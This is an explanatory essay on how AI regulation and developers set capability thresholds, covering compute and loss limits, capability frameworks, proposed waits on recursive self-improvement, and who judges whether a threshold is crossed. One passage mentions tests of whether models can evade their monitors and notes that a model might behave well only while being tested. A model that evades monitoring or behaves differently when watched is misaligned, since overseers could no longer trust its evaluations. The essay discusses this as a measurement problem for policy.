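| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If its revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and follow it |
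| US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to tell the federal government about its training plans and safety tests |

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most capable models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

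European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the EU law as regulating general-purpose models by their capabilities. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to have "high-impact" capabilities, defined as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer can argue that it falls short, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. California defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of its capabilities.

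Developers can calculate how much computation a training run will use before it begins, but they can't test a model's abilities until there is a model to test. Training runs of this size cost millions of dollars, so students and small firms are exempt without a special clause. By the time legislators picked these numbers, adding computation had been improving models for years. This relationship has limits, so the executive order set a much lower figure for biology, where a small model trained on the right data could also be dangerous.

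### How quickly the line goes out of date

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a way to check California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. Outside estimates of their training compute had generally been too high.

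Some of the strongest models of 2026 therefore fell outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic's figure seems comparable with the threshold in SB 53, because both include the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The law probably still covers Anthropic, since a developer needs only one model above the threshold, and a reply to the post points out that "most" leaves open the possibility that the largest Claude models exceeded it. But the duty to publish a report applies to each model separately, so Anthropic's reports on models below the threshold would be voluntary.

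The threshold also goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The paper puts models from different years on one scale. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if a third model took both of their tests. With enough overlapping results, researchers can estimate how capable each model is and how hard each test is, and then compare how much computation the same level of ability needed at different dates.

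At that rate, an ability that costs 10²⁶ operations today costs 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ after *t* years. That is 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two, and it drops below 10²⁵ after a little over 15 months. If efficiency grew only threefold a year, the tenfold drop would take 25 months, and if it grew tenfold, 12 months. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. By the end of 2026, then, a developer should be able to match a model that only just reached the Californian line at the time with about a tenth of the computation. (This assumes that dangerous abilities become cheaper as fast as average benchmark scores do, which nobody has shown.)

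How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. If legislators want to monitor whoever is at the frontier, they can tolerate models with older abilities falling below the threshold, as long as the newest models stay above it. Kaplan's disclosure is bad news for that purpose because some of the newest models did not. If legislators want to control a particular danger, they need the threshold to keep covering older abilities, since help with making a pathogen will be no less harmful in 2028 because better models exist by then. The EU's definition of "high-impact" fails to ensure this because it compares a model with its most advanced contemporaries.

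The Commission can amend its threshold, and from 2027 a Californian agency must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions. But to keep covering models as capable as a 10²⁶ model from 2025, California would have to divide its threshold by six every year, to about 4.6 × 10²³ by 2028. A great many universities and small companies could train a model of that size, so the exemption for small developers would be gone. A compute threshold therefore can't stay easy to administer and keep covering the same level of danger for more than a year or two. It works better as a first filter for deciding whose models to examine more closely, which is roughly how the EU uses it.

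The same arithmetic affects several proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. As backslashN notes, they assume that computation outside those clusters will stay too weak to be dangerous for some time, and Anthropic's figure suggests that this period may be short.

### Pretraining loss and Kaplan's alternatives

Kaplan published the figure in a reply to OpenAI. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a limit based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. A lower loss means better predictions. Under his proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

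Pachocki backed this up with the losses of 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A threshold set 0.1 below the best model's loss would have taken four and a half years to reach at the old pace, but would take less than eight months at the new one.

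Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects better methods as well as bigger budgets. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) includes a comparison from Kaplan that shows the weakness of loss. The scores in that comparison come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same stitching method as Ho and colleagues.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
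|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. This made o1 and o3 much more capable but barely changed their pretraining loss. Kaplan thinks a low loss guarantees a certain level of ability, but a model with a higher loss may reach that level too. He also worries that a limit would push laboratories to build smaller raw models and train them more heavily, and possibly less safely, afterwards. Kaplan isn't a neutral judge, because his company would be subject to any shared limit, but the losses that count most against the idea are OpenAI's.

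A shared limit on loss would also be hard to apply in practice, because each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units. A loss of 0.89 at OpenAI has no known equivalent at Anthropic. Laboratories would all have to measure loss on the same text and keep that text out of their training data.

Kaplan would keep sharing loss figures but base the limits on three other measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the laboratories would check the figures for models that nobody else can see.

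These measures are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to use. A model's capabilities can be scored only once it exists, and the tests can saturate, as FrontierMath's hardest tier did within 14 months. A model that recognises the test for evading monitors might behave well only during the test. The speed-up of research is the most relevant of the three measures and the least settled, because even METR, with unusual access to Anthropic, could give only a wide range for it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers some simpler indicators, including the share of research that AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. These help track trends, but nobody has proposed a value at which any of them should stop a training run.

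### What a model can do

AI companies' own safety rules mostly set thresholds by a model's abilities rather than by proxies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers specify in advance which abilities would create an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. Its example is the ability to help people with only a basic technical background create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

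The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds for biology and for AI research. In biology, a model is "High" if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021. In AI research, a model is "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". The next level, "Critical", includes a model that produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

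The 2021 and 2024 baselines are a sensible precaution. Without them the standard would rise every year as people got used to better tools, and no model might ever reach it. But the wording leaves open the hardest judgement, which is how much help counts as "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps towards a weapon, some with the model and some without. If 10% succeed without it and 16% with it, somebody at the company has to decide whether six percentage points are enough.

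Anthropic made two such judgements in the autumn of 2026. It has a lower biology threshold for help with existing weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, from September, treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that the tests would give advance notice of a sudden jump in ability. The September judgement required fairly little of Anthropic, which had been using the relevant safeguards since 2025, whereas finding in November that the higher threshold had been crossed would have called for stronger ones. Outsiders should therefore want more support for the November judgement than for the September one, although this difference is not evidence that the November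 judgement was wrong.

For AI research, the tests became inadequate earlier. Anthropic used to define its first threshold as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was doing so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule this out. According to the model's system card, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for such a researcher within three months. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the company had reached the right answer, but by a process that was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for the next big model. The staff surveyed work with the model every day and know a lot about it, but they also have a stake in its release, and a survey of 16 could easily miss a view held by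 one in thirty of their colleagues.

### Acting before the answer is clear

When a test gives no clear result, a good approach is for the company to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards to prevent it from helping with weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, as it had for every earlier model, though it had not established that the model had done so. OpenAI took the same approach to biology two months later with ChatGPT agent.

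This precautionary activation reverses the usual burden of proof, so the safeguards go on unless someone shows that the model is safe. Whether that is reasonable depends on how bad each mistake would be. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be a thousand times as bad as putting needless safeguards on a harmless one, the safeguards are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above about one in a thousand. No company could honestly claim, from the tests it has, that the chance is lower than that.

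The drawbacks of this approach are that models refuse some biologists' legitimate questions and that nobody ever learns in which month a model became dangerous. The exact date hardly matters for a warning, though it would matter to a historian.

The method works in biology because the safeguards affect only a small part of the model's use. Anthropic could filter a narrow set of conversations and keep selling the model to everybody else. In AI research, acting as if a model had crossed the line might mean that a company couldn't use it for its own most valuable work, while competitors went on using theirs. Companies therefore have much less reason to be cautious in AI research, where the measurements are worst, and this is a strong argument for a rule that applies to all of them.

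### A wait before each model builds the next

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a rule in an outline for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he opposes stopping AI development but wants what he calls a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Lifland (2026) quotes the proposal at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. AI companies have used models for years for routine jobs such as writing code that filters training data. Amodei wants a line somewhere between that and a chain of models each building its successor with no human intervention or understanding. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a qualified agency could make the wait substantially longer.

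The proposal does not define "significantly greater". A law would have to, by specifying a scale, a margin on that scale and a model to compare with. Anthropic's own scores, which Faisal reports, show how much the choice of comparison model matters. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140. If the margin were 8 points and each model were compared with the one before, neither 3.6 nor 3.7 would have had to wait, although together they gained 10 points. A company could avoid every wait by releasing its improvements in small steps. A law could close this loophole by comparing each model with the last one that served a full wait. Version 3.7 would then have been compared with 3.5 and, at 10 points ahead, would have triggered the rule.

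The law would also have to specify when the period it sets begins, because a half-trained model may already be good enough to help with research, and companies often keep training a model after they start using it. It would have to define "use" as well. If the law bars a new model from designing experiments but lets it write code that filters data, a company will have an incentive to describe as much of its work as possible as filtering data.

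Regulating a model's age instead of its strength would avoid most of these questions. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies use only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Inspectors would still need a definition of "finished", but they would not have to measure capabilities. However, a nine-month rule is much harsher than a 60-day one, and companies would resist it far more.

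Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait on its own as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model for research on improving future ones. Amodei has said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI companies to a driver speeding through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he now thinks the offer amounts to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

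Two groups have tried to put numbers on the effect:

| Length of wait | Delay to superhuman AI researchers (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's figures in the second row are for a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain why the delay is so modest: during the wait, researchers keep using the best model already allowed, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The total delay is still longer than a single wait because every new generation has to go through one. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research speeds up, so their agreement is little evidence that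 the model is right. Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement. The delay would be shorter if "significantly greater" exempted the small ones.

Amodei had written earlier that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these figures, his rule would provide about four months. The rule might still be worth having, because an agency with the power to extend the wait could do so in an emergency, and companies would already have practice complying.

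### Who says yes or no

Announcements that a threshold has been crossed have so far usually come from the company that built the model. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. In September 2026 the company announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the goal, and said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

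Nobody outside OpenAI could have shown the announcement to be false, because "intern" came with no pass mark. OpenAI gave more informative figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. Readers can use these figures to judge whether "intern" is a fair label. Unlike the label, the figures could also serve as a trigger, provided that someone other than OpenAI chose and marked the tasks.

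A declaration of AGI once had large financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer. Under their original arrangement, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover such a system. The board therefore controlled a decision from which OpenAI stood to gain. In October 2025, the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research. The companies' announcement did not name the panel's members or give them a definition of AGI to apply.

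The arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026 the companies amended the deal so that OpenAI pays Microsoft its share through 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032. The payments no longer depend on technological progress, including whether AGI has arrived.

Outside evaluators have no such stake in the answer, but they depend on the company for evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR saw a draft of the company's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions, but the risk report rested substantially on evidence that the public could not see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access and allowed them to publish their main conclusions. It then removed most of the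 evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Anthropic allowed METR to disclose the removal, and METR did so. The stated reason may well be genuine, but readers still have to take the conclusion on trust, much as outsiders do with the unpublished ethics report on the Anthropocene vote.

Governments can demand evidence that evaluators can only request. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that deserves attention. But the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In November, the Commission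 questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

California has so far left more of the work to companies. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and lets the state check their claims. The idea was to learn about the risks before writing detailed rules. In November 2026, a report for the governor recommended that the state set the standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, order a shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations are not yet law, and a cap would need the same line between ordinary and dangerous self-improvement that Amodei is looking for.

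| Who decides | Who gains from a yes | Who gains from a no | What outsiders can see | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on its research intern | OpenAI, with investors and recruits | Its competitors | Success rates that OpenAI estimated | Nobody |
| Anthropic, on its biology thresholds | People whom a weapon might harm | Anthropic, which avoids the cost of stronger safeguards | The company's system cards | Nobody outside the company |
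| The expert panel on AGI, October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI | Microsoft | No members and no definition | The companies did not say |
| The European Commission, on systemic risk | People whom the model might harm | The developer | The list of designated models | The developer |

Officials have interests too. A minister may prefer not to declare a threshold crossed when trying to attract investment from AI companies, or may prefer to declare it after a scandal. But a developer that disagrees with the European Commission can submit arguments against the classification, ask for a reassessment six months after the Commission designates its model, and go to the EU's courts. In California, the attorney general has to sue to collect a penalty, so a judge hears the company's side.

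Hardly anyone can appeal when a developer wrongly decides that its model has not crossed a threshold. If Anthropic had been wrong about Mythos 5.2, the people at risk would have had no procedure for contesting the decision and no access to most of the evidence. The closest thing to such a procedure in current law is a clause of SB 53 that protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it works only if someone inside the company disagrees with the decision and is willing to say so.
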